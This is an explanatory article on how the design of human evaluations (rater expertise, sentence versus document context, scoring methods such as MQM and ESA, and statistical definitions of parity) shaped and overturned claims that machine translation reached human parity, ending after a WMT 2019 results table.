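# How evaluation design can create or overturn claims of human-level AI performance

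## What did the first claim of human parity in translation measure?

Researchers say a system has reached human parity, or is "human-level", when people judge its work no different in quality from human work on a given test. They call it superhuman when judges rate its work significantly better than the human work in the comparison. Every such claim depends on how the comparison was designed: who did the human work, who judged it, how much the judges saw, which texts or tasks were tested, and what counted as a difference. The effect of these choices is best documented in machine translation.

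In March 2018 a team at Microsoft reported in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) that its system matched professional translators. Google researchers had come close to such a claim in 2016, but only for average bilingual translators on some test sets. Microsoft released its data, and by August Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) had asked new judges to compare the same machine and human translations for *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*. Professional translators who read whole articles preferred the human version by 104 judgements to 74, excluding ties. Because the translations were identical in the two studies, the different results must come from how the teams collected and analysed the judgements.

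### How people judge a translation

Both teams took their texts from the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). WMT runs a yearly contest, the shared task, in which research groups translate the same unseen texts and people judge the results. Bojar, Federmann and colleagues (2018), in *Findings of the 2018 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT18)*, count 103 submissions from 32 institutions that year. Each year the organisers build a new test set by taking articles from online newspapers and having professionals translate them. The set that Microsoft used, newstest2017, has 2,001 sentences, and its articles date from August 2016, according to WMT's announcement of that year's contest, *Shared Task* (2017).

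A reference translation is a professional's translation of a test text, usually used as an answer key. Automatic metrics such as BLEU score a machine translation by how much of its wording overlaps with the reference. This is quick and cheap, but it penalizes good translations that use different words. Hassan and colleagues reported that Google Translate's output earned a BLEU score of 47 against a reference that translators had made by correcting that same output, but 18 against a reference that translators had written from scratch. Human judges ranked the output lowest among the translations they compared. The team considered reference-based scoring nearly useless for translations close to human quality, which is why parity claims depend on human raters.

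Raters can judge a translation on adequacy, which is how well it keeps the meaning of the original, and on fluency, which is how well it reads in the target language. A translation can do well on one and poorly on the other. A rater needs to know both languages to check adequacy against the original, but needs only a good command of the target language to judge fluency.

There were also two common ways of recording a judgement. In pairwise ranking, the rater sees two translations and picks the better one, usually with the option of calling a tie. The result doesn't show whether the winner was slightly better or far better. In direct assessment, the rater sees one translation at a time and moves a slider between 0 and 100. The idea goes back to Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2013), who worried in *Continuous Measurement Scales in Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* that raters kept disagreeing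 with one another and even with their own earlier scores. They suspected that five-point scales were partly to blame, since a rater may repeatedly have to choose between two categories that both fit badly. With a continuous scale, researchers can also adjust for harsh and lenient raters, and they can plant repeated and deliberately damaged sentences to find raters who are not paying attention.

Finally, raters need something to compare the translation with. In reference-based judging, the WMT standard in 2017 and 2018, they read the machine's English beside a human reference translation and rate how well it expresses the reference's meaning. Raters don't need to know Chinese, so they are easy to find, but the human translation is the standard for comparison and can't also be rated against the machine's. In source-based judging, raters compare the translation with the original text. They must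 be bilingual, but the human translation can be included anonymously as one more "system" and judged under the same conditions as the machines. Any direct test of parity needs something like this arrangement, which Microsoft adopted.

### Two definitions of parity

Hassan and colleagues first defined parity as a bilingual person judging a human translation and a machine translation to be equivalent in quality. To extend this from one sentence to a test set, they used a statistical definition, under which a machine has achieved parity if there is no statistically significant difference between the scores people give its translations and the scores they give the corresponding human translations.

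The first definition requires a person to judge that two things are equally good, while the second requires only that a statistical test find no significant difference between them. A researcher running such a test assumes that there is no real difference and calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. If the answer is 5% or less, researchers conventionally call the difference significant. If it is more, the researcher has not shown a difference, possibly because none exists or because the ratings were too few or too noisy to reveal it. Läubli and colleagues noted in a footnote that the word "parity" may lead readers to expect evidence of equivalence, which the second definition does not require.

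The Microsoft paper acknowledges much of this. It uses parity to mean only that the machine's quality is statistically indistinguishable from that of the human translations, not that the machine outperforms people or makes no errors. Microsoft worded the claim more loosely in a post on its Translator blog, *Neural Machine Translation reaches historic milestone* (2018), which announced a system that could translate from Chinese to English "with the same accuracy as a human". A longer announcement from Microsoft (2018) was more careful and referred to sentences from news articles in one commonly used test set.

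### How Microsoft ran the test

The best of the systems, Combo-6, pooled candidate translations from nine neural translation models. Each model proposed eight candidates for a sentence, and a scoring step picked one from the pool. Like nearly all systems of its day, it translated each sentence without using the rest of the article.

Microsoft ordered a new human translation from a translation vendor because the one that came with the test set was known to contain errors. It told the translators to work from scratch, without online translation engines. This version, called Reference-HT in the paper, is the "professional human translation" of the headline claim. The evaluation covered nine sets of translations: Reference-HT, two other human-made versions (the original WMT reference and the corrected Google output), and the output of three of Microsoft's combined systems, two online services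 and the winner of the 2017 contest.

The raters were bilingual crowd workers, people hired online for short tasks. In *Attaining the Unattainable?*, a re-examination of the claim, Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018) pointed out that the original paper does not explain how Microsoft selected the raters or what they knew about translation. Fifteen raters took part in each round, or campaign, and each worked for about two hours. They saw one Chinese sentence and one English candidate at a time, in random order and without the surrounding article, and used the slider to answer one question: "How accurately does the above candidate text convey the semantics of the source text?" This question is about adequacy. Nobody asked the raters whether the English read well, although bad English may have lowered the scores they gave.

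Raters use a slider differently, so the team standardised the scores. From each score they subtracted that rater's own average, and they divided the result by that rater's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rater's scores spread:

z = (score − rater's mean) / rater's standard deviation

If a strict rater averages 50 with a standard deviation of 20, and a generous one averages 75 with a standard deviation of 10, a 60 from the first and an 80 from the second both become a z-score of 0.5. Each is half a standard deviation above that rater's average. Zero is the average of the translations the raters saw. A z-score therefore measures how a translation compares with the other eight sets in the same test, not how good it is in absolute terms. The paper warns against comparing scores across campaigns with different line-ups.

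The team included deliberately damaged translations to catch careless raters, and threw out the work of anyone who failed to mark them down. In WMT's own 2018 evaluation, Bojar and colleagues found that only 37% of the workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk passed a similar test. Passing it shows that a rater reads the sentences and notices gross damage, which is much easier than telling a good translation from a slightly better one.

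Finally, the team averaged each system's scores and compared the systems with a rank-sum test. This test pools the scores of two systems, sorts them from lowest to highest, and checks whether one system's scores rank higher than chance would explain. The team then grouped the systems into clusters, so that every system in a higher cluster scored significantly above every system in a lower one, and treated systems in the same cluster as tied.

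The main result pooled three campaigns, with at least 1,827 ratings per system. The machine system, Combo-6, averaged 69.0 on the 100-point scale and 0.237 after standardisation, while the new human translation averaged 68.5 and 0.220. Both were in the top cluster, so the machine had reached parity by the second definition.

The 1,827 ratings cover roughly 200 different sentences, each rated about nine times. All three pooled campaigns used the same sample of sentences and almost the same raters, and three people scored every item in each campaign. This repetition is a good check on whether raters are consistent, but it provides no information about other sentences. To test other sentences, the team ran three more campaigns on three fresh samples.

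| Campaign | Combo-6, raw | Combo-6, standardised | New human translation, raw | New human translation, standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample 1, first round | 69.9 | 0.256 | 68.6 | 0.186 |
| Sample 1, second round | 68.6 | 0.225 | 68.6 | 0.233 |
| Sample 1, third round | 68.4 | 0.229 | 68.5 | 0.240 |
| Sample 1, pooled (headline) | 69.0 | 0.237 | 68.5 | 0.220 |
| Sample 2 | 67.9 | 0.177 | 68.6 | 0.212 |
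| Sample 3 | 65.3 | 0.147 | 67.4 | 0.251 |
| Sample 4 | 65.2 | 0.179 | 66.6 | 0.254 |

The human and machine translations shared the top cluster in all six campaigns, the result Hassan and colleagues stress. But on standardised scores the human translation was ahead in five of the six, including all three on fresh sentences, and the machine's lead in the pooled figures comes entirely from the first round. The team chose not to pool results across samples because raters who have seen different sentences are harder to put on one scale. That reason is defensible, but it means the headline result comes from the one sample where the machine did best. Although the gaps are small and may be noise, a reader who saw only the last three rows of the table would probably describe the machine as close behind.

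### What the team controlled for and what it left open

The evaluation was careful by the standards of its time. The paper lists the ways such a comparison can mislead and describes a safeguard against each. The team repeated the rating campaigns to guard against inconsistent raters, drew fresh samples in case one set of sentences happened to favour a system, and used the damaged translations to screen out inattentive raters. It also entered three combined systems to check that Combo-6's result was not a fluke, and the other two also tied with the human translation. The people who built the systems had no access to the new human translations. Christian Federmann, the co-author who had helped develop WMT's rating software and co-organised its evaluations, took no part in building the systems.

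The team went beyond WMT's usual procedure in several ways. They had translations judged against the source instead of a reference, collected scores for all nine versions of every sampled sentence, and had three people do each task. Over the six campaigns they gathered at least 2,520 ratings per system, compared with 2,421 in WMT's own evaluation the year before. They also checked 500 of Combo-6's sentences for errors and found wrong words in 7.6%, grammatical faults in 6.3%, missing words in 5.5% and mistakes with names in 4.4%. They did not run the same count on the human translation, so these figures don't show which of the two had more mistakes.

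Microsoft released the new human translations, its systems' output and every individual rating, with an anonymous code for the rater and the start and end times of each judgement. The stated purpose was to let outsiders check the claim. Few companies that announce a milestone give critics enough data to challenge it, and most of what researchers have since learned about this case depends on that release.

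The researchers acknowledged the limits of the result. They had tested one language pair in one direction, on news, and did not claim that the finding would carry over to other languages or subjects, especially where training data are scarce. They also wrote that parity holds only relative to a specific set of human translations. Arul Menezes, who helped lead the project, told Microsoft's news service that the conditions were a "best-case situation" for data and resources. A colleague, Ming Zhou, added that the system had not yet been tested on real-time news.

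Läubli and colleagues, who later criticized the evaluation, credited the team with following best practice. Two years later, in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020) attributed the finding of parity to weaknesses in the evaluation design, but noted that this design was still considered best practice. The field had developed its practices to rank machine systems against one another. A shortcut in the evaluation that hurts all the machines about equally does not change their ranking. But some shortcuts hide exactly the things that human translators do better, which distorts a comparison between humans and machines.

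In a small source-based trial of English-to-Czech translation at WMT in 2018, one machine system scored significantly above the human reference. The organisers, Bojar and colleagues, advised readers not to conclude that the system had matched or beaten people, partly because raters saw sentences without their surrounding context and the raters' training was unknown. The field has since moved to methods in which raters mark the errors in a translation. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) describes two of these, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) and Error Span Annotation (ESA), as the de facto gold standards at WMT.

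### Five choices inside one verdict

A verdict of "human better", "parity" or "machine better" depends on the design of the comparison as well as on the machine. Microsoft's verdict of parity meant that bilingual crowd workers, reading single sentences from newstest2017, gave Combo-6's translations and one vendor's translations scores that did not differ significantly in a rank-sum test. There were reasonable alternatives for all five choices in that design: the raters, the length of the text they read, the test set, the human translation and the statistical test.

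| Choice | Microsoft's study | An alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Rater | Bilingual crowd workers | Professional translators |
| Amount of text shown | One sentence, in random order | The whole article |
| Human comparator | One new translation from one vendor | A translation from another vendor |
| Items | Sentences from all of newstest2017, half of it first written in English | Only articles first written in Chinese |
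| Statistical rule | Parity if no significant difference appears | Parity only if any difference falls within a stated margin |

The rating scale is also a choice, though probably a less important one. The organisers of WMT's 2016 evaluation tried both ranking and direct assessment, and the two methods agreed closely on the order of the systems, with correlations between 0.92 and 0.997 for translation into English. Those systems varied widely in quality, so the result is weaker evidence that the scale matters little when the translators being compared are nearly equal.

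Läubli and colleagues changed several of these things at once. They hired professional translators as raters, used only articles first written in Chinese, and replaced the slider with a choice between two versions. Within their experiment, they varied whether raters saw single sentences or whole articles and whether they could see the Chinese. They kept Microsoft's human translation for comparison. They said explicitly that this was not a direct replication and that a different outcome did not mean either team had made a mistake. Because several things changed together, comparing the two headline results cannot show which change mattered. To find out, researchers had to go back to the released data and examine the choices one by one.

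## Does it matter who judges the translations?

A crowd worker who passed Microsoft's check for careless rating may still overlook a wrong tense or a slightly inaccurate technical term. Missing such errors makes human and machine translations look more alike, even though raters miss them in both.

### How missed errors shrink a gap

Take an invented example in which a human translator makes an error in 30% of sentences and a machine in 50%. A rater who catches 80% of the errors finds fault with 24% of the human's sentences and 40% of the machine's, a gap of 16 percentage points. A rater who catches only 25% finds fault with 7.5% and 12.5%, a gap of 5 points. If a rater catches the same share of errors in both texts and marks no false ones, then

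observed gap = share of errors caught × true gap

A smaller gap is harder to tell from chance. Suppose each rater reads 200 sentences from each translation. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the careful rater's less than once in 1,000 tries, but a gap as large as the careless rater's about once in 10. By the statistical definition Hassan and colleagues used, the careless rater's result counts as parity, although both raters read the same texts.

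More ratings can compensate for a rater who misses errors evenly. With 300 sentences per translation, the careless rater's 5-point gap would already count as significant. But a rater may also miss more of the machine's errors than the human translator's, for example because the machine's mistakes are in sentences that read smoothly. If the rater catches 80% of the human translator's errors and 40% of the machine's, the observed error rates are 24% and 20%, and the worse translation appears better. Extra ratings from the same kind of rater would only make that wrong result look more certain.

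### Professional translators against researchers

Toral and colleagues tested whether expertise affects how raters judge Microsoft's released translations. They used five raters. Two were professional Chinese-to-English translators, one a native speaker of Chinese and the other of English. The other three were language-technology researchers, all native Chinese speakers with advanced English. The raters saw each Chinese sentence with its neighbours and ranked three English versions: Microsoft's human translation, Combo-6's output and Google Translate's. The team compared the two groups on 299 sentences from articles first written in Chinese, because it had found that the original language also affects the result.

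The team turned the rankings into scores with TrueSkill, a method that Microsoft researchers developed to rate players of online games. It treats each comparison of two translations as a match. A win raises the winner's estimated strength and lowers the loser's, and a surprising win moves both estimates further. After many matches, each translation has an estimated strength and a margin of uncertainty.

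| | Professional translators | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Human translation | 2.247 | 1.324 |
| Combo-6 | 1.197 | 0.940 |
| Google Translate | −3.461 | −2.268 |
| Human lead over Combo-6 | 1.050 (significant) | 0.384 (not significant) |
| Agreement within the group (kappa) | 0.254 | 0.130 |

The professionals judged the human translation better than Combo-6's, while the researchers' rankings would count as parity. The researchers made more judgements than the professionals (2,088 against 1,785), so a shortage of data doesn't explain the difference. Measured in TrueSkill scores, Combo-6's lead over Google Translate is about a third smaller in the researchers' rankings than in the professionals', and the human translation's lead over Combo-6 is almost two-thirds smaller. This is what one would expect of raters who recognise large differences in quality but miss small ones, though TrueSkill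 scores have no natural unit and Läubli and colleagues warn that they are hard to interpret.

The last row of the table measures how often raters in the same group agreed, after allowing for chance:

κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

Here P(A) is the share of comparisons on which two raters agree, and P(E) is the share on which they would agree by guessing. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. If two raters agree on half of their comparisons and would agree on a third by guessing, kappa is 0.25, about what the two professionals reached. With the same one-third guessing rate, the researchers' kappa of 0.130 means they agreed on about 42% of comparisons. These figures cover only the first 18 articles, after which one of the researchers stopped. On all 49 articles the difference is smaller, with a kappa of 0.265 for the professionals and 0.196 for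 the two researchers who finished.

The experiment is suggestive, but five people are too few to represent whole professions. The non-professionals were language-technology researchers rather than crowd workers, and Toral and colleagues left open whether that background affected the results. The effect of expertise is also hard to separate from that of native language, because the only native English speaker was one of the professionals. The professionals also agreed with each other so little that a different pair might have ranked many sentences differently.

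The examples in the paper suggest that the professional translators were not biased towards human translations. In one passage, the human translator had misspelled "Los Angeles" and left out the words for "downtown" and "history". Both professionals ranked this version below Combo-6's, while two of the three researchers rated the two versions equally good. The researchers tolerated human errors as well as machine errors.

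Several earlier studies had found that the pooled judgements of crowd workers, with proper quality control, came close to those of machine translation developers. But Läubli and colleagues point out that those studies tested older and weaker systems, whose errors were easier to see, and that the developers were usually not professional translators either.

### Marking errors instead of giving a score

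Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, ran a much larger comparison at Google. They wanted raters to show what was wrong with a translation before anyone put a number on it, so they adapted MQM, a framework from two European research projects. An MQM rater highlights each error in a segment, which is usually a sentence or a short passage, and labels it with a category such as mistranslation, omission, grammar or awkward style. The rater also decides how severe it is. A major error may mislead the reader. A minor one is noticeable but leaves the meaning intact. The researchers then add up penalty points:

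| Error | Points |
|---|---|
| Major error | 5 |
| Minor error | 1 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Segment too garbled to mark error by error | 25 |
| Neutral remark, such as a personal preference | 0 |

A segment scores 6.1 if it has a mistranslated word that changes the meaning (5), an awkward phrase (1) and a misplaced comma (0.1). Raters mark at most five errors per segment, so the worst possible score is 25. Researchers average each segment's scores across its raters, then across all segments. The weight of 5 for a major error is a judgement call. The team tried weights from 1 to 10 and chose 5 because it best combined stable rankings with the ability to tell systems apart.

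The texts came from WMT's 2020 contest. For each of two language directions, the team chose ten translations, including three human versions for English to German and two for Chinese to English. One of the German versions, Human-P, was a deliberately free paraphrase of an existing translation. Four sets of judgements were then available for comparison:

- WMT's own scores from 0 to 100, which came from researchers and translators for English to German and from crowd workers for Chinese to English;
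- scores from 0 to 6 from crowd workers, one per segment;
- scores on the same 0-to-6 scale from six professional translators, three per segment;
- MQM marks from six other professional translators, three per segment.

The table shows the human versions and, for each direction, the machine system that did best under MQM. A lower MQM score is better.

| Translation | WMT rank | Crowd, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | MQM |
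|---|---|---|---|---|
| **English to German** | | | | |
| Human-B | 1st | 5.31 | 5.16 | 0.75 |
| Human-A | 4th | 5.20 | 4.90 | 0.91 |
| Human-P (paraphrase) | 10th | 5.04 | 4.32 | 1.41 |
| Best machine system | 3rd | 5.11 | 3.95 | 2.02 |
| **Chinese to English** | | | | |
| Human-A | no score | 5.09 | 4.34 | 3.43 |
| Human-B | 9th | 5.03 | 4.29 | 3.62 |
| Best machine system | 1st | 5.04 | 4.03 | 5.03 |

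Under MQM, every human translation beat every machine translation. For English to German, the human translations had fewer major errors and fewer minor errors than any of the machines', so no weighting of the two could have put a machine ahead. For Chinese to English, WMT's raters had ranked Human-B last of the nine translations they scored, but under MQM it came second of ten.

### Was it the rater or the task?

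The jump from 9th to 2nd may not be due only to better raters, because the rating task changed too. WMT's Chinese-to-English raters compared each translation with a human reference and did not see the Chinese. They also gave an overall score, whereas the MQM raters marked errors. Comparing the two sets of scores from 0 to 6 helps separate the effect of the raters' skill from the effect of the task, because the crowd workers and the professionals used the same scale and both saw the source text.

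On that scale, changing the raters alone changed the verdict. Crowd workers scored the German paraphrase slightly below the best machine translation (5.04 against 5.11), while professionals scored it clearly above (4.32 against 3.95). The Chinese-to-English Human-B translation rose from 7th with crowd workers to 2nd with professionals. The crowd's ten averages all lay between 4.83 and 5.11, so a small shift could move a translation several places, which makes that rise less dramatic than it sounds. The narrow range also suggests that the crowd workers could hardly tell the translations apart.

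The crowd workers also seem to have missed errors unevenly. They took 0.69 points off a perfect 6 for the German Human-B, about 82% of what the professionals took off. For the best German machine they took off 0.89, only 43% of the professionals' deduction. People use scales differently, so these percentages are rough, but they should be closer if the crowd workers had been equally inattentive to both translations. Freitag and colleagues think that crowd workers prefer literal translations, which are easier to check against the source, and mark down freer ones like the paraphrase, a bias that would hurt good human translators most.

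Switching from the professionals' overall scores to MQM changed the results much less. Both methods put all the human translations first and ranked the machines similarly. The gap between human and machine looks wider under MQM, which the team attributes partly to raters having to justify each deduction by pointing to an error. In this study, the skill of the raters determined whether human or machine translations ranked first, and marking errors mostly made the result clearer. The comparison between professionals and the crowd is imperfect because each segment had three professional ratings and only one from the crowd. Averaging three ratings reduces noise, but it would not by itself lower the machines' scores so much more than the human ones.

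The professional MQM raters also differed in harshness, with individual average scores up to about 20% above or below the mean for German and 30% for English. This had little effect on the comparison because each rater judged all ten versions of an article, so a harsh rater was harsh on all ten.

According to *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025), WMT later revised its procedures to prioritize professional translators over crowd workers, although crowd workers remain the most convenient choice for some tasks.

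### A lighter method, and what its raters miss

MQM is slow and needs trained raters, who are scarce for many languages. In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) proposed ESA as a compromise. The rater marks each error as major or minor, without choosing a category, and then gives the segment a score from 0 to 100 with the marks still in view. The evaluation uses the score, and the marks are meant to make the rater look for errors before choosing it. In a test on English-to-German translations, ESA raters took a median of 34 seconds per segment, compared with 49 for MQM. ESA ranked 95% of system pairs the same way as WMT's high-quality MQM ratings.

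The same experiment shows that results from one method can vary widely with the raters. Kocmi and colleagues hired raters with MQM experience to repeat WMT's MQM evaluation on the same translations. The new raters marked 0.53 errors per segment, compared with 3.37 for WMT's raters. The team attributed the difference mainly to the change of raters. They had also planted strings of random words in some translations to test the raters' attention. MQM raters marked 76% of the planted errors and ESA raters marked 56%, though the ESA raters often lowered the score without marking anything.

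The paper assumes that the human translation should be the best, and criticises WMT's older scoring method partly for putting it in the second group of systems. That assumption may be reasonable when choosing a method for ranking machines, but a test of parity can't rely on it, because whether the human translation is better is what the test is meant to find out. Evidence that one group of raters is better has to come from somewhere else, such as the share of known errors they find.

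In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2025) at the Russian technology company Yandex had two new groups judge English-to-Russian translations from WMT's 2024 contest. The first group used ESA, the same method as WMT's raters, but its members were native Russian speakers with verified advanced English. The second group were professional translators who had time to work slowly. They used a more detailed method called RATE, which has five levels of error severity and separate scores for accuracy and fluency.

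| Raters | Errors marked per segment | Median minutes per segment |
|---|---|---|
| WMT's raters, using ESA | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| Yandex's bilingual raters, using ESA | 3.34 | 2.46 |
| Professional translators, using RATE | 4.66 | 6.31 |

WMT's raters had marked only 21% of the errors that the professionals found. As in the invented example, missing errors made the translations harder to tell apart. On this sample, WMT's scores left seven of the eight translations statistically tied, while the professionals' scores on a comparable scale separated all eight into seven groups. Popov and colleagues acknowledge that the professionals differed from the other raters in both skill and method, so the last step in the table reflects both differences. The fivefold increase between the two ESA groups is better evidence that the choice of raters matters.

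More observant raters do not always favour the human translator, however. In 2020, professional raters put every human translation ahead of every machine. In 2024, on a different language pair, professionals scored the best machine system higher than the human translation for accuracy (83.65 against 80.81) but lower for fluency (84.08 against 87.08). Both differences were real, but the two averages were almost equal. Raters who miss most errors would have reported a tie in both years, and in 2020 they would have done so only because they missed the errors that separated the translations.

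The same group measured skill and task separately in *Beyond Prompts*, again for English to Russian. They used professional linguists' marks as the answer key and counted how many of the marked errors other raters also found.

| Raters | All errors found | Severe errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Another professional linguist, two translations side by side | 46.8% | 65.3% |
| Bilingual non-professionals, side by side | 39.3% | 55.7% |
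| Bilingual non-professionals, one translation at a time | 31.8% | 49.8% |
| WMT's raters | 12.3% | 26.6% |

Professional training adds 7.5 percentage points when the task stays the same, and a side-by-side display adds another 7.5 when the kind of rater stays the same. The task therefore mattered as much as the training here, which makes it look more important than it did in 2021. Most of the errors WMT's raters marked were real, but they marked very few. Even a second professional found fewer than half of the errors in the key, so what counts as an error is partly a matter of opinion, though less so for severe errors.

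Organisers still use less skilled raters because professionals cost more. *Beyond Prompts* estimates that having professionals rate 10,000 segments once costs about $48,900, compared with $6,500 for non-professionals. An evaluator built from three AI models found 60% of the errors listed in the answer key, more than the second professional, for about $1,700. Before using such an evaluator to test parity, researchers would need to know that it catches errors in human and machine translations equally well, as they would with human raters.

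### Showing several translations at once

The side-by-side advantage has led to a new version of ESA. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) showed professional translators one, two, three or four Japanese translations of the same English document on one screen. The raters marked the errors in each translation and scored it from 0 to 100. The study compared ten translations, nine by machines and one by a professional translator. With three on the screen, the average time per segment fell from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds, and the typical disagreement between two raters fell from 20 points to 17.

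The human translation's position also changed. When raters saw one translation at a time, it scored 75.5 and came fifth, 4.9 points behind the best machine. When they saw three at once, it scored 81.3 and came third, 1.9 points behind, and with four the gap was 1.4 points. The raters came from the same pool and judged the same translations, so the display alone may have more than halved the machine's lead. The paper reports no significance test for this change, and the comparison covers only one human translation in one language pair.

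It is also unclear why the human translation gained. Zouhar and colleagues expected that an error in one translation would help raters notice errors in another, but raters marked only 1.5 errors per segment with three translations on the screen, compared with 1.9 with one. A stronger translation on the same screen also biased a translation's score, lowering it by about half a point on average. That is small compared with most differences between systems, but not compared with a gap of 1.4.

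*Pearmut* (Zouhar and Kocmi, 2026) describes a rating platform that now lets organisers switch easily between direct assessment, MQM and ESA, and show raters one translation at a time or several. WMT's 2026 contest uses it for its human evaluation. The platform also offers a form of ESA in which an automatic tool first marks likely errors and a human rater then corrects those marks, so the resulting judgement is only partly human.

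## How much of the text must a judge see?

Microsoft's raters saw one sentence at a time, in random order. Even an excellent rater working this way will miss some errors, because a sentence can look fine by itself but not fit with the others. According to Läubli and colleagues, Google researchers had noted in 2016 that their raters did not always understand sentences drawn at random from longer texts.

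### Errors that appear only across sentences

One article in Microsoft's released data is about a festival in Hong Kong's Victoria Park. Its first two sentences, which Läubli and colleagues discuss in their 2020 follow-up, use the same Chinese name for the event. The human translator wrote "2016 Ullam Cultural Festival" both times, but Combo-6 wrote "2016 Ullambana Cultural Festival" in the first sentence and "2016 Python Cultural Festival" in the second. Anyone who reads the two together can tell something is wrong, even without knowing Chinese.

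A rater who gets only the second sentence reads that a federation of local societies is holding a Python festival in the park from 12 to 14 July. The English is grammatical and the event is possible, so a rater who is judging fluency, and therefore doesn't see the Chinese, has no reason to take off points. A bilingual rater can check the Chinese name, but may not recognise it, or may assume that "Python" is the event's official English title. Combo-6 also added "July" where the Chinese gives the days but no month, an error that a bilingual rater can catch from the sentence alone.

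Names are also a problem in other articles. The machine translation of a six-sentence story about a Chinese app uses three different names for the app, "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move", where the human translator consistently used "WeChat Move the Car".

Pronouns are another source of errors, because Chinese often leaves out words such as "his" or "her" that a translator may add in English. One article says that the Olympic shooter Zhang Binbin spends little time with "family", without a possessive. The human translator left it that way, but Combo-6 added "his", although Zhang is a woman. A rater who doesn't know that would find "Zhang Binbin and his family" acceptable, and the evidence of her gender may be several sentences away.

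Ambiguous words work the same way. *Transforming machine translation* (Popel, Tomkova and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that had to translate "magazine" into Czech, which has one word for the part of a gun and another for the publication. It chose correctly, probably because "gun" was in the same sentence. If "gun" had appeared only in the previous sentence, a system that translates sentence by sentence would have had to guess, and a rater who saw only that one sentence could not have recognized a wrong guess. Translations can also lose the links between sentences, such as "however" or "as a result". In the articles they inspected, Läubli and colleagues found that the human translator chose these connecting words better.

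Judging single sentences can also lead raters to mark errors that aren't there, and these count against the human translator. Someone translating a whole article may move a detail from one sentence to the next because it reads better there. Popel and colleagues point out that a rater who sees the sentences separately will find an omission in one and an addition in the other.

Errors of this kind are not very common. For the 2020 follow-up, a bilingual co-author checked 150 sentences in context without knowing which translation was the machine's. Twelve of the machine's sentences had an error that showed only in context, compared with six of the human translator's, a difference that could be due to chance. Some inconsistent names were counted separately. But a rater who reads a whole article is more likely to see at least one such error. If they occur at random at those rates, about half of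 the machine's eight-sentence articles would contain at least one, as would about 28% of the human translator's.

### The same translators, with and without the article

Läubli and colleagues designed their 2018 experiment to measure how much this matters. In a two-by-two design, they varied the amount of text (a single sentence or a whole news article) and whether raters could see the Chinese. They asked raters who could see the Chinese which translation better expressed its meaning, and asked the others which text was better English. Every rater judged both sentences and articles but answered only one of the two questions.

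Raters compared Combo-6's output with the human translation from Microsoft's own release, side by side, with ties allowed. They were professional translators with an average of 13.7 years of experience, four for each question, and each earned about $189 for judging 55 articles and 120 sentences. Some of those items were attention checks, in which the team had shuffled the words of one translation into nonsense, leaving only the first and last tenth in place. The raters called a tie on 1 of 40 nonsense articles and 5 of 128 nonsense sentences, and preferred the real translation in all the others. The team had replaced one fluency rater who did badly on these checks.

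| Question | Text shown | Machine better | Tie | Human better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Single sentence | 49.5% | 9.1% | 41.4% |
| Adequacy | Whole article | 37.0% | 11.0% | 52.0% |
| Fluency | Single sentence | 31.7% | 17.3% | 51.0% |
| Fluency | Whole article | 22.0% | 28.5% | 49.5% |

The team tested these preferences with a sign test, which ignores ties and calculates how often a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven. For adequacy on single sentences, a coin would do so about 24% of the time, so the machine's small lead means little. For adequacy on whole articles, where the human translator led, the figure is less than 5%, and for both fluency results it is less than 1%.

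The adequacy rows matter most for Microsoft's claim, because Microsoft's raters had judged adequacy on single sentences. Läubli and colleagues replaced the crowd workers with experienced professionals and still found no significant difference in adequacy on single sentences. The professionals favoured the human translation on adequacy only when they could read the article, so expertise alone did not overturn the verdict. The two professionals in the experiment by Toral and colleagues ranked the human translation higher sentence by sentence, but they read the sentences in order and alongside the neighbouring ones.

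Microsoft's design also did not ask raters about fluency. The fluency rows show that raters preferred the human translator's English even in single sentences, so asking about fluency might have broken the tie without showing raters more text. This result surprised Läubli and colleagues, because researchers regarded fluency as the main strength of neural translation. Läubli and colleagues suggest that the machine's more literal English may have looked better to the adequacy raters, most of whom were native speakers of Chinese. When fluency raters saw the whole article, they chose the machine less often and called more ties, but they did not choose the human version more often.

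The experiment was small, and the single-sentence results are its weakest part. Some raters had judged sentences from articles they also read in full, so the team dropped those raters' sentence judgements, leaving two raters per question. On adequacy, the two remaining raters preferred the machine by 103 sentences to 86, while the two dropped raters had preferred the human version by 98 to 76. The dropped raters may have remembered the articles, or they may just have had different tastes. With all four included, the vote on single sentences is 184 to 179 for the human translation, which makes the shift to 104–74 on whole articles look less dramatic. The evidence for a shift is somewhat stronger because both remaining raters moved toward the human translation when they judged articles. One went from 59–42 for the machine to 26–24, and the other from an even 44–44 to 25–10 for the human.

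Articles might also give a clearer result because each contains about eight sentences, so small differences between two translators can add up even if no error crosses a sentence boundary. This would normally strengthen whichever preference raters already had, but they had hardly any on single sentences. It could still explain part of the change if the machine's errors were fewer but worse, which the experiment can't rule out.

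### A machine that won in 2018 and lost in 2019

A second case comes from a small trial of English-to-Czech translation at WMT in 2018, in which a system from Charles University in Prague averaged 84.4 out of 100 and the human reference averaged 78.6. Seventeen raters judged sentences without context, on adequacy only. The organisers, Bojar and colleagues, called the trial a pilot and wrote that WMT's style of evaluation needed updating for languages with plenty of training data.

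*Findings of the 2019 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT19)* (Barrault, Bojar and colleagues, 2019) reports four separate comparisons on a new set of articles. Each includes a new human translation and the system that had won in 2018. The scores are standardised.

| What the raters scored | Who ran it | Human | 2018 system | Human lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentences, no context | Microsoft | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
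| Single sentences, no context | WMT | 0.63 | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| Sentences in order, within the article | WMT | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Whole articles | WMT | 0.92 | 0.53 | 0.39 |

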